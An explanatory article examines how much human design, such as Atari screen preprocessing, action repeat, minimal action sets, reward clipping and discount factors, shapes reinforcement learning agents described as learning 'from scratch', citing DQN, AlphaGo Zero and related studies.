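# Human design choices in reinforcement learning systems said to learn from scratch

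## What claims of learning from scratch say, and what every learning agent is given

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to earn higher scores. The method became famous through games, and developers have described several game-playing systems as learning "from scratch", "tabula rasa" (Latin for a blank slate) or without human knowledge.

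Phrases like "learning from scratch" refer to what people left out of a system. People still always supply something, because somebody has to connect the program to a task before it can try anything, and how they connect it affects what it learns. A design choice is anything about the task, the interface or the training that an engineer fixed and the system did not learn. Judging a claim of learning from scratch requires finding the design choices and estimating how much of the system's final behavior comes from them.

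### The parts of a learning problem

Breakout, a video game for the Atari 2600 console, is a convenient example. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks at the top. Each broken brick earns points based on its color, and the player has five lives, according to *Breakout*, a page in the Farama Foundation's documentation for the software researchers use to run the game.

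The learning program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets back a reward. In Breakout, the observation is a picture of the screen, an action might be moving left, and the reward is normally the number of points just scored. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end, such as a single game. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions given what it has observed, and learning means changing the policy.

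The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, defines it as a tuple of five parts:

M = ⟨X, A, ρ₀, R, P⟩

X is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions. ρ₀ gives the probability of starting in each state. The reward function R assigns a number to taking a given action in a given state, and the transition function P gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the current state must contain everything that bears on what happens next, so knowing the history would not improve a prediction.

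The agent tries to maximize the discounted return, which is the sum of the rewards from time t to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) sets it to 0.99 for DQN, a neural network that takes in Atari screens and estimates the return each action would bring. At 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, so no policy can be called best until someone has chosen R and γ. Castro points out that if the same algorithm runs with two different discount factors, it is unclear which of the two optimal policies is better.

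Breakout on a screen does not quite satisfy the definition because two different states can look identical. A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Researchers call a task partially observable when the observations leave the true state uncertain. The formal version adds to the tuple a set Ω of possible observations and a function O that gives the probability of each observation for a given state and action. The usual remedy is to give the agent memory. Mnih and colleagues define the state as the complete sequence of screens and actions so far, which formally restores the Markov condition, but their network receives only the last four processed frames.

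### Between the game and the learner

An agent that learns Breakout plays it on Stella, an emulator (a program that imitates the Atari hardware). Stella takes in joystick signals and outputs an updated memory and screen, but no rewards. Those come from the next layer, the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). According to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the paper that introduced it, the ALE turns each game into a standard reinforcement learning problem by identifying the score and whether the game has ended. People had to do that work game by game. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) notes that each game "has to be specifically targeted", because the score has to be read from the console's memory and somebody must identify the conditions that end an episode. The ALE also lists the joystick inputs worth offering in each game. For Breakout,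 it lists four of a possible eighteen: do nothing, fire, right and left.

A library of wrappers sits between the ALE and the agent. A wrapper is a layer of code that alters observations, actions, rewards or episode ends. Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers*, the documentation of one such library, lists the usual alterations. If the agent chooses "left", for example, the wrapper sends that input for four frames in a row, Stella moves the paddle, and the ALE calculates the points earned. The wrapper then merges the last two frames, removes the color, shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels and sets the reward for a broken brick to 1, whatever the brick's color. If the ball got past the paddle, the wrapper also signals that the episode is over, even if the player has lives left and the game continues.

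Some wrappers include knowledge of how to play. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, Breakout stays frozen at the start and after every lost life until the player presses fire. Some libraries press the button for the agent.

Jülg, Krack and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Control Stack*, formally define a wrapper as W = ⟨f, g, P′, R′⟩. The function f translates the inner environment's states into the states the agent receives, g translates the agent's actions into inner actions, and P′ and R′ are optional replacements for the transition and reward functions. Applying W to a decision process M yields a new decision process M′, which another wrapper can then take as its M. The paper uses wrappers for robot arms, where adding a camera or a gripper means adding a wrapper, so this arrangement is not specific to Atari. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement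 Learning Environments* (2026) describes a similar layering for simulated environments in general, with a core that deals with the agent, a simulator underneath, and an adapter that translates between them.

Strictly speaking, an agent trained this way has learned M′, not Breakout. Castro builds his argument on this difference. Researchers state an algorithm for an abstract M but report scores from code, and they seldom specify how the two correspond. Options in the ALE and in the wrapper libraries alter X, A and P, so these can't be assumed to be the set of screens, the set of joystick positions and the emulator. The lost life is perhaps his clearest example. By default, it ends the episode in the libraries Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL but not in Gymnasium or Dopamine. Two groups can therefore run the same algorithm on the same game and be solving different problems. In Castro's own runs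 with DQN, this one option had a large effect on performance. The objective also differs, because agents train on discounted rewards while researchers report undiscounted totals.

Castro doesn't object to wrappers themselves, but he wants results that transfer to new problems, and he asks researchers to publish how the abstract problem corresponds to the code. His argument also applies to claims of learning from scratch. "The agent learned Breakout from the screen" describes the abstract game and leaves out the design choices in the code. The argument doesn't show that any particular choice mattered much, which would take an experiment. A team that publishes its full settings has addressed the complaint.

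### What the developers wrote

In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1991) reported training a neural network on backgammon by having it play against itself (self-play). He wrote that the network, with "zero knowledge built in", could "learn from scratch" to play at a fairly strong intermediate level. He called the approach "knowledge-free" (the quotation marks are his) because the input was a plain encoding of the board, without precomputed features of good play, and the network observed only its own games. His claim covered the inputs and examples but not the learning parameters, which the same paper says he set "after a certain amount of parameter tuning".

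The 2015 DQN paper, published in *Nature*, is more carefully worded than its reputation suggests. The abstract describes the agent as "receiving only the pixels and the game score as inputs", and the main text refers to "only very minimal prior knowledge". The methods section lists that knowledge: that the input consists of images (the reason for using a convolutional network), the score, the number of actions but not what each one does, and the number of remaining lives. The life count does not fit the abstract's "only". The list also describes the score as unmodified, although the same section reports that Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards during training. Their earlier paper, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), was more complete on one point, naming the terminal signals and the set of possible actions alongside the video and the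 reward. In *From Pixels to Actions*, a blog post that accompanied the *Nature* paper, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) used a stronger phrase, asking how an agent could learn Breakout "totally from scratch".

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, as "starting tabula rasa". The abstract qualifies the title with the phrase "without human data, guidance, or domain knowledge beyond game rules", and the methods section lists the knowledge the program did use. Google DeepMind's announcement (2017) made a broader claim, describing the technique as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". For both DQN and AlphaGo Zero, the publicity makes broader claims than the methods section, and most people see only the publicity.

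### Three readings of the claim

Someone who says that a system learned from scratch may mean that it used no human examples, or that it used no domain knowledge beyond a stated list. Domain knowledge is information about one task, such as the rules of Go, that would have to be replaced for another task. A reader may also take the phrase to mean that no human choice guided the solution. These three claims differ greatly in strength, and different evidence bears on each.

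A reader can tell whether a system used human examples from its training record, which shows where the initial weights came from, whether expert games or demonstrations were used at any stage, and what the program played against. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and trained on its own games. AlphaGo Master had the same network design and learning algorithm but started from supervised learning on human games, so only AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples. DQN and Tesauro's network also learned without them. This is a modest claim, however, because a system that copies no human moves can still depend heavily on how people designed its reward.

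Checking a claim about domain knowledge requires a list of that knowledge to compare with the code. Silver and colleagues supply a usable test: they count the items that "would need to be replaced" before their program could learn a different game of the same general kind. By this test, an unlisted fact about one game counts against the claim, while a learning rate that suits many games doesn't. DQN kept the same design and settings across 49 games, apart from the number of outputs, so almost nothing in DQN itself would need replacing for it to learn a game other than Breakout. But the ALE contains the code that reads Breakout's score, the code that detects the end of the game and the list of four actions, all of which would need replacing. Whether they count against the claim depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Mnih and colleagues call their agent "privy only to the inputs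 a human player would have", and a human player does see the score and notice when the game ends. However, the human has to read these things off the screen, while the agent gets them as separate, clean signals.

The definitions imply that some human choice guides the solution in any working system. If the designers chose no reward, so that R was zero everywhere, every policy would have a return of zero and be optimal, and there would be nothing to learn. For learning to happen, somebody must supply an R that ranks some behavior above other behavior, and such a ranking is guidance. The choice of observations and actions matters in a similar way, because it determines which policies are possible.

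Atari's game designers made the score, but researchers decided to use it as the reward. Castro favors benchmarks that people built for other purposes, as Atari games were, because researchers cannot have bent the tasks, even unwittingly, toward their own methods. Still, the choice of reward affects how agents play. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) notes that in some games an agent can maximize its score by looping through small rewards while ignoring what human players would consider the main goal.

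A machine could make some of the design choices for a learning agent. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) had a language model write the code for the agent's interface, meaning its observations and rewards. They trained agents on each version and used an evolutionary search to improve the versions that worked, keeping the learning algorithm and its settings fixed. The best interfaces reached success rates of 99, 99 and 85 percent on three grid-world tasks of rising difficulty, whereas raw observations with a reward only for success failed on all but the easiest. When the search could change the reward but not the observations, success on the two harder tasks was 19 and 1 percent. The interface evidently determined whether the same learner succeeded or failed. People still wrote the task descriptions and the measure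 of success that the search used to select interfaces.

The weaker claim that nobody specified the particular strategy can still hold. In Breakout, DQN learned to dig a tunnel around the side of the wall and send the ball through it to destroy many bricks from behind. The published list of prior knowledge does not include tunnels. The game's scoring and physics make tunnelling effective, but the agent found the strategy. Credit for such a result belongs partly to the learning and partly to the set-up.

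The sensible order for checking a claim of learning from scratch follows the signals from the game to the learner. Observations and actions come first, because they limit what any policy can respond to and do. Next comes the reward, including any changes wrappers make to it, and then where episodes start and what triggers the termination signal. After that comes whether the program can consult a correct model of the game or search ahead through possible moves. Tuning follows, since engineers tune by running the whole system and watching the results. Mnih and colleagues, for example, chose DQN's settings by an informal search on five games, including Breakout. Tests come last, because an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component and measures the difference, can only measure a component that somebody has already identified.

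## What the agent sees and what it can do

An Atari 2600 produces 60 pictures a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide, in a palette of 128 colors. Code processes these pictures before DQN receives them. Other code determines which joystick inputs the network can choose from and how long each choice lasts. Most Atari research still uses nearly the same settings, and several groups have measured the effects of changing them.

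### From the screen to the network

A color frame contains 100,800 numbers (210 × 160 × 3). To save computing time, Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale and reduced it to 84 by 84 pixels, which left 7,056 numbers. In 2013 they shrank each frame to 110 by 84, then cropped it to a square that roughly covered the playing area. They cropped it only because their graphics-card code required square inputs. According to *Frame Skipping and Preprocessing for Deep Q Networks on Atari 2600 Games* (2016), a blog post based on the source code of a re-implementation, the 2015 version squeezed the whole screen into the square, which left the score visible. The 84-by-84 format is still the default in all the libraries that Castro compared.

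Greyscale makes the task harder in one respect, because many Atari games give each kind of object its own color. Earlier learning programs had a separate input channel for each of the 128 colors, which nearly gave them a labelled map of the objects on the screen. Mnih and colleagues considered these channels significant prior knowledge, and their network had to learn to detect objects without them.

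"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2013) also suggests how much a more helpful observation can improve scores. It quotes results for HyperNEAT, which evolves networks instead of training them by reinforcement learning, with two kinds of input. HyperNEAT's best game of Breakout scored 52 with a hand-engineered detector that supplied the location and type of each object, but only 4 with color channels. The detector version did better in all seven games. DQN's best Breakout game, from grey images, scored 225. The comparison is rough because these are single best games, but it supports the claim that DQN learned to find objects that other systems were given.

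Merging frames lets the program see objects that some games, because of the console's hardware limits, draw only in every other frame. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* explains that the glow of a 1970s television screen faded slowly enough to hide the gaps. A learning program receives the frames without that glow. If a laser appears only in odd-numbered frames and the program looks only at frames 4, 8, 12 and so on, it will never see the laser, however long it trains.

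Mnih and colleagues ran into this problem in Space Invaders. They noticed that the lasers were invisible when the agent saw only every fourth frame, so they showed it every third frame instead. This was the only setting that differed between their games. The 2015 version uses a general remedy, taking the larger of each pixel's values in two successive frames, so that a bright object drawn in either frame remains visible. This works because most flickering objects are brighter than their background. A dark object flickering on a light background would disappear.

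### Why the network gets four pictures

The agent receives a stack of four frames because a single frame of Breakout can't show motion. If the ball is at row 50, column 40 of the processed image, an agent that sees only that frame must respond the same way whether the ball is rising or falling.

A second picture settles the matter. If the ball was at row 46, column 37 four frames earlier, its velocity is the change in position divided by the time:

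v = (50 − 46, 40 − 37) / 4 = (1, 0.75)

The ball is falling by one row per frame and moving right by three quarters of a column. If the paddle is 30 rows further down, the ball will reach the paddle's row in 30 frames, between 22 and 23 columns to the right. Two pictures are enough for this estimate as long as the ball hasn't bounced between them. More pictures can reveal a bounce or a change of speed.

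The spacing of the pictures also affects how much motion the agent can see. A ball that falls one row per frame on the original screen falls only 0.4 rows per frame once the image has shrunk from 210 rows to 84. Over four consecutive frames it would move 1.2 rows, which is barely visible. Over four pictures taken four frames apart, it moves 4.8 rows.

The whole procedure is easiest to follow with numbered frames. Suppose each action lasts four frames, and write xₙ for frame n after shrinking and removal of color. At the decision that follows frame 16, the network receives four pictures:

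max(x₃, x₄), max(x₇, x₈), max(x₁₁, x₁₂), max(x₁₅, x₁₆)

At the next decision, after frame 20, max(x₁₉, x₂₀) replaces the oldest picture, so successive inputs share three of their four pictures. Half of all frames (1, 2, 5, 6 and so on) never reach the network. Each input spans 14 frames, a little under a quarter of a second, and leaves out anything older unless its effects are still visible on the screen.

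The published descriptions of DQN didn't make clear that successive inputs overlap, and one blogger learned this only from the source code. Castro's formula for the input, which he offers as an approximation, has uneven gaps between the pairs of frames.

Castro tested these settings by training DQN with different numbers of stacked frames and different frame skips. He used Atari-5, five games that other researchers had selected because results on them predict results on the full collection, and trained five agents per setting with different random seeds. He presents the results as learning curves and concludes that both choices can have a big impact on performance. However, stacking four frames is not specific to Breakout, and a person watching the screen also sees motion.

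### The joystick and the paddle

The Atari joystick has eight directions and a center position, each with or without the fire button, which gives 9 × 2 = 18 possible inputs. Many games ignore some of them. In the shooting game Phoenix, for example, only left, right, down and fire do anything, so pushing the stick up and to the left has the same effect as pushing it left.

The ALE's minimal action set for each game omits inputs that have no separate effect. It has four actions for Breakout and eight for Phoenix. Most libraries use the minimal set unless the researcher turns it off. The set is domain knowledge, but a person with a joystick would pick it up in a minute or two.

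The ALE's designers made a larger change to Breakout and Pong. People originally played both games with a paddle controller, a smoothly turning knob that let them set any position directly. The ALE replaced the knob with discrete left and right actions. Castro notes that choices like these can make a game easier or harder than its makers intended.

*CALE* (Farebrother and Castro, 2024) extended the benchmark to continuous actions. The emulator is the same, but the agent outputs three continuous numbers instead of picking an action from a list, and a threshold turns those numbers into joystick events. This lets algorithms built for continuous control, such as Soft Actor-Critic, play the same games as DQN. The threshold is an added design choice. It sets the joystick's sensitivity, which Castro reports affects performance. CALE did not include the paddles, so Breakout still lacked its original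 control.

It is unsettled how much the minimal set matters. Castro trained DQN with and without it, again with five seeds per setting, and found that it can have a large effect. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki compared minimal and full sets on Atari in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), using PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the probability of each action directly. They also tried a version in which the agent chose the stick position and the fire button separately. They found no clear difference when they averaged the results over six games and five seeds. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, the version with separate choices scored almost a quarter higher. In the racing game Enduro, both versions with all the inputs beat the minimal set, although the additional inputs gave the agent nothing new to do.

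Kanervisto and colleagues did not expect their conclusions to depend on the learning algorithm. The disagreement with Castro casts some doubt on that, though the two studies also used different games. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that DQN picks the action with the highest estimated return, while PPO does not. The more estimates DQN compares, the more likely it is that one of them is too high by mistake, and redundant actions add estimates without giving the agent anything new to do.

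Redundant inputs can also make a given behavior more or less likely when an agent acts at random. In Phoenix, three of the 18 inputs move left without firing, so a random choice does this one time in six, compared with one in eight for the minimal set. An agent exploring at random is therefore more likely to keep moving left with the full set.

### How long an action lasts

The original reason for repeating actions was to save time. Running the emulator for a frame takes much less computation than running the network, so Mnih and colleagues' agent could play roughly four times as many games in the same time by choosing an action only on every fourth frame. It then made 15 decisions per second of play instead of 60.

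Repetition also affects what an agent can discover. DQN begins by acting entirely at random, and in 2013 the share of random actions fell to 10 percent only after a million frames. Suppose a game gives a reward only to a player who holds one particular input for 20 frames, a third of a second. With n equally likely actions, each lasting k frames, the probability of doing so by chance from a given moment is

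(1/n)^(20/k)

With six actions and a repeat of four, the agent has to make the same choice five times in a row. The chance of doing this at random is 1 in 6⁵, or 1 in 7,776, and a random player would first manage it after about ten minutes of play on average. With 18 actions and the same repeat, the chance is 1 in 18⁵, or about 1 in 1.9 million, and the average wait is 37 hours. With six actions and no repeat, the chance is 1 in 6²⁰, and the average wait is more than two million years.

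These figures assume that only one input works. In the Phoenix example, three inputs have the same effect, so the odds with all 18 would again be 1 in 7,776. The length of the repeat is therefore often more important than the length of the action list. Repeating each action also makes random movement cover more ground. A paddle moving at random with a repeat of four typically ends up about twice as far from its starting point as one that gets a new random action every frame.

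Skipping more frames gives the agent less control, because it can't react while an action is running. Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015), in *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, measured this trade-off in six games. They evolved small networks that received the positions of objects rather than images, and skipped 0, 20, 60 or 180 frames between decisions. The table gives the best setting for each game, with the average score over five runs.

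| Game | Frames skipped | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0 | 15.4 |
| Breakout | 0 | 34.2 |
| Q*bert | 20 | 3,380 |
| Beam Rider | 60 | 1,663 |
| Space Invaders | 60 | 1,912 |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,258 |

In Seaquest, a submarine game, the best agents made one decision every three seconds. Agents that used the same setting in Breakout always scored zero, because they have to move the paddle to the ball in time. A bad frame skip, the number of frames between decisions, can make a working learning algorithm look as if it doesn't work.

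The results at the high settings call for some caution because Braylan and colleagues scored each run by its best single game so far, and the ALE at that time always responded identically to the same inputs. An agent that makes 20 decisions a minute needs only a short sequence of lucky choices to do well in such a game, and it can then replay them. The Seaquest result does have some independent support. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) describes networks that read the console's memory. One of them scored 2,064 in Seaquest when each action lasted 8 frames and 2,093 when it lasted 30. Another scored 2,284 with 8 frames and 2,044 with 30. In Breakout, 8 frames gave slightly weaker results than 4.

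A short action repeat is a drawback when comparing agents with people, because it permits strategies that depend on superhuman reflexes. Braylan and colleagues mention that such strategies have appeared in Bowling and Video Pinball, among other games. DQN makes 15 decisions a second, which is easily fast enough for them.

Why should giving up control ever help a learner? Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, give a mathematical answer. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a once in state s and then acting as well as possible. Let Q*(s, a²) be the return if the agent has to take a twice before it can choose again. They call the largest difference between the two, over all states and actions, the price of inertia:

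Δ = max [Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, a²)]

It is large in a task where one unwanted repetition is a disaster, and small where the agent can easily recover. With a repeat of d steps and a discount factor γ per step, the best achievable return falls by at most

Δ (1 − γᵈ⁻¹) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᵈ))

This is zero when d is 1 and grows with d. But a learner's estimates of its returns are imperfect, and it loses some return to these errors at every decision. The bound on that loss contains the factor γᵈ / (1 − γᵈ), which shrinks as d grows because the agent makes fewer decisions. With γ at 0.99, the factor falls from 99 with no repeat to about 24 with a repeat of four. An intermediate repeat is therefore likely to be best, and it should be longer when the price of inertia is low and the estimates are poor. Both bounds describe the worst case, so they explain the pattern but don't predict the best repeat for a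 particular game.

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues tested this on a small grid containing pits, where they could control how much inertia hurt the return by changing the penalty for falling in. The best possible return always fell as the agent had to take each action more times in a row. But when they made pairs of neighboring squares share one estimate, so that the learner's estimates had to be imperfect, the agent did best when it took each action more than once in a row.

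They found the same in Acrobot, a standard test in which the agent swings a two-jointed arm up to a given height. A repeat of three worked best. Lowering the discount factor also makes distant rewards matter less, so they tried it as an alternative. The lower discount factor cut the time to reach the goal by 11.8 steps, to 95.6, but a repeat of five with no discounting did better.

The Acrobot result also weakens Castro's argument that DQN's sensitivity to frame skip and frame stacking is a sign that the Atari screen doesn't show the full state. Sensitivity to stacking is reasonable evidence for this, since stacking only adds earlier observations. But sensitivity to frame skip isn't, because repeating actions made a difference even in Acrobot, where the observations include the speed of both joints and leave nothing hidden.

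Their most striking result comes from simulated soccer, where they trained one defender in a two-against-two game with a single reward at the end. A defender choosing actions at random prevented a goal in 10 percent of episodes with no repeat and in 15 percent with a repeat of 128. Training with no repeat made the defender only modestly better than random. A defender trained with a repeat of 32 outperformed one from Helios, the team that won the RoboCup competition in 2010 and 2012. Both versions used the same learning algorithm, and the researchers had tuned its other settings for the version without a repeat.

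An engineer who picks the action repeat for each game thus supplies information about how fast that game moves. DQN avoids this by using a repeat of four for every game except Space Invaders, but four suits some games better than others. In *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (2016), the agent learns the repeat instead.

Reports of action repeat are easy to misread. Braylan and colleagues count the frames skipped, so DQN's repeat of four is a skip of three in their terms. *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (2018) uses "frame skip" to mean a 25 percent chance at each frame that the emulator replays the previous input. Reports of the amount of training can also be misread. *Go-Explore* (2019) distinguishes game frames, which the emulator produces, from training frames, on which the agent acts. There are usually four game frames for each training frame, so the usual training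 run of 200 million game frames contains 50 million decisions. A reader who confuses the two counts will be off by a factor of four in judging how quickly a system learned.

### Choosing the actions by hand

Atari is a mild case, since 18 inputs is already a short list. Doom, a first-person shooter from 1993, gives learning agents 38 buttons and five continuous controls. Kanervisto and colleagues surveyed how competitors handled such games. The winner of one track of a Doom competition reduced the controls to six actions, and the winner of the other to 256 combinations of buttons. A driving agent for Grand Theft Auto V had three. (The list for Minecraft comes up later, with the systems that play it.)

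The competitors had mostly relied on intuition, so Kanervisto and colleagues tested the common changes one at a time. Replacing continuous controls with a few discrete ones had the clearest benefit. In Doom, agents that turned with a continuous mouse movement failed to learn in every scenario except the simplest, walking to an object in a room. With discrete controls, someone has to choose how far each turn goes. If the angle is too large, the agent can't aim precisely, and if it is too small, the agent needs many steps to face the right way and learns slowly. The disadvantage of continuous controls may partly come from the software. In a simple navigation task, they were the slowest to learn with one library but did better than tank-like controls with another.

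Removing actions had mixed effects. In Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional platform game, agents learned more slowly in every version that let them walk backward. An agent choosing at random between forward and backward mostly undoes its own progress. In the harder Doom scenarios, agents did better with more buttons. Having fewer buttons made the task easier to start learning but limited how well an agent could play.

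An overly short list of actions is hard to spot from a learning curve, because the curve rises quickly and then levels off, just as it would if the agent had mastered the game. Designers can find out by putting some actions back. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend this approach, starting with only the necessary actions and adding others once the agent can learn. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) warns that changing the action list can be difficult to tune and sometimes hurts performance.

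The experiments on StarCraft II, a strategy game with hundreds of basic commands, are the most relevant to claims of learning from scratch. At any moment, most commands are unavailable. A common technique, action masking, sets the probability of the unavailable ones to zero, so the agent never has to learn which they are. Masking was crucial for learning in a small task about producing soldiers, helped considerably in one about gathering resources, and made no difference in two about moving and fighting.

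Kanervisto and colleagues then removed every command that a task didn't require. In the soldier and resource tasks, scores were higher from the start of training, when the agents were still acting at random, so that early advantage came entirely from the people who wrote the list. Researchers could easily check for this effect in any system with a hand-picked action list by reporting what a random player scores with the same list.

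Designers can also build skills into the actions. The soccer defender chose among four skills: marking a player, reducing the angle to the goal, going to the ball and defending the goal. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues implemented these skills, and the agent learned when to use each one. It did not have to learn how to run to a moving ball or that defenders should mark opponents.

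## How designers alter the reward

In Atari games, wrappers clip large rewards and the discount factor shrinks later ones. In other tasks, designers add extra rewards. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe clipping and discounting as ways of "sculpting the agent's objective", because the agent then optimizes a different goal from the one researchers measure.

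### Clipping

Mnih and colleagues wanted the same training settings to work for every game, but the games score on very different scales. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. DQN learns by comparing its estimate of the return with a target based on the reward it has just received, and a bigger gap means a bigger correction to the network. The learning rate multiplies every correction. In a game with large rewards, the rate has to be small, or the corrections will wreck what the network has already learned. In Pong, the same rate would leave the network almost unchanged. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) measured the raw corrections and found that their typical sizes differed between games by a factor of more than a million.

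The 2013 version of DQN replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. The 2015 version clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect because Atari scores are whole numbers. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that this clipping might hurt performance, since the agent "cannot differentiate between rewards of different magnitude".

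Suppose one policy earns ten rewards of 1 in a game and another earns two rewards of 100. Ignoring discounting, their true scores are 10 and 200, but their clipped scores are 10 and 2, so training favors the first policy. If every reward in a game is positive, the clipped total is the number of rewards, so the agent learns to score often, regardless of the size of each reward.

Reward clipping can remove an agent's incentive to knock down more pins in Bowling. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot et al., 2018) describes a one-throw version of the game in which any policy that knocks down at least one pin is optimal after clipping, because every positive score earns the same reward. In the full game, Rainbow, a successor to DQN that also trained on clipped rewards, averaged 30 points, compared with 35 for a random player and 161 for a typical human. The paper's agent, trained on unclipped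 rewards, scored 216, but it also learned from human demonstrations, so clipping may explain only part of the difference.

Counting rewards works well in most games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that collecting many rewards of any size happens to suit the design of many Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore consider clipping a form of domain knowledge, because it assumes that frequent scoring leads to high scores, which is a good assumption for Atari but not for tasks in general. Silver and colleagues' test, based on what would need replacing for another task, gives a mixed result. DQN used one clipping rule for all its games, so the rule contains no facts about any particular game. But it reflects knowledge of Atari games as a group, and an engineer would have to reconsider it for a task where the size of a reward matters.

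### Learning from rewards of different sizes

PopArt, the alternative that van Hasselt and colleagues proposed, leaves the rewards alone and rescales the learning targets. It keeps running estimates of the mean μ of the targets Y and of their mean square ν, and uses them to calculate a standard deviation σ:

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ = √(ν − μ²)

The number β sets how fast the estimates change. The network learns to predict the normalized target (Y − μ)/σ. If the targets were the two true scores above, 10 and 200, their mean would be 105 and their standard deviation 95, so the normalized targets would be −1 and 1. These targets are small, and the better policy still has the higher one.

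A complication is that changing μ and σ would also change every prediction the network has already learned. Let z be the output of the network's last hidden layer, and let w and b be the weight and bias of its final layer. The predicted return is σ(wz + b) + μ. Whenever the statistics change to μ′ and σ′, PopArt adjusts the final layer to compensate:

w′ = wσ/σ′

b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

For example, with w = 2, b = 1, z = 3, μ = 0 and σ = 1, the prediction is 7. If the mean then rises to 5 and the standard deviation to 4, the formulas give w′ = 0.5 and b′ = −1, and the prediction is 4 × (0.5 × 3 − 1) + 5, which is still 7.

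Van Hasselt and colleagues also found that agents trained with clipping, PopArt and raw rewards played differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with clipped rewards did not favor ghosts over pellets, while the PopArt agent hunted ghosts and scored higher. Restoring the true rewards did not raise scores in every game. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, but scored higher.

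Clipping can also make a task easier to learn. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent learned all 57 games. Its median score was 110 percent of human performance with clipped rewards and 101 percent without clipping. An otherwise similar agent without PopArt reached almost 60 percent with clipping and close to zero without it.

Pohlen and colleagues compress the estimated returns instead, using the function

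h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.01x

It grows roughly like a square root for moderate values, so it turns a return of 10 into 2.4 and a return of 200 into 15.2. If Q is the network's compressed estimate, the learning target is

h(r + γ max h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))

The algorithm uses the inverse h⁻¹ to restore its estimates for the next state s′ to their original scale, takes the value of the best available action a′, adds the reward r, and compresses the result again with h. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards at the time.

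Because h always increases, compression preserves the order of returns. Pohlen and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same if the environment is deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same result. If results are random, the best policy may change. Suppose one action earns 40 points for certain and another earns either 0 or 100 with equal probability. The gamble earns more on average, 50 points, but its average compressed value is 5.0, against 5.8 for the certain 40 points, so the agent learns to take the certain points. The Atari console is deterministic, but some researchers add randomness to it, and the proof then no longer applies.

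### How far ahead the agent looks

The discount factor also changes what the agent is trying to achieve. The weights on all future rewards add up to

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

This sum is often called the effective horizon. With γ at 0.99, it is 100 decisions, or about 6.7 seconds of play at DQN's 15 decisions a second. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but one 30 seconds away has only about 1 percent of the weight of an immediate reward.

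Researchers report the undiscounted score, so an agent choosing between 10 points now and 20 points 100 decisions later would score higher by waiting. But in training with a discount factor of 0.99, the later reward is worth 7.3 points, so the agent learns to take the 10. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest this short-sightedness as one reason for the Time Pilot result, where going after the mothership earned points soon but lowered the score in the long run.

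The horizon in seconds also depends on the action repeat. Without a repeat, the same 100 decisions would cover only 1.7 seconds. A designer who changes the repeat but leaves γ alone therefore changes how many seconds ahead the agent looks.

Researchers accept the mismatch because a shorter horizon often makes learning easier. Hessel and colleagues showed this with a row of nine states, where the agent started in the middle and could move left or right. Each move left lost the agent a point, moves right earned points, and there was a large reward at the right-hand end. An agent that weighted all future rewards equally should have gone right, but the agents earned the most per step with discount factors between 0.5 and 0.9, and did worse with higher ones. Hessel and colleagues also tried an algorithm that adjusts its own discount factor during training. Starting from 0.95, a poor setting for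 this task, it lowered the factor and did about as well as agents using the best fixed value.

Long horizons are possible but take extra work. In Montezuma's Revenge, several hundred decisions can separate one reward from the next. Pohlen and colleagues raised γ to 0.999, which gives a horizon of 1,000 decisions, or about 67 seconds. To keep training stable, they had to penalize updates that changed the network's estimates for the next state. When they removed this penalty, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance later collapsed.

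### Adding rewards along the way

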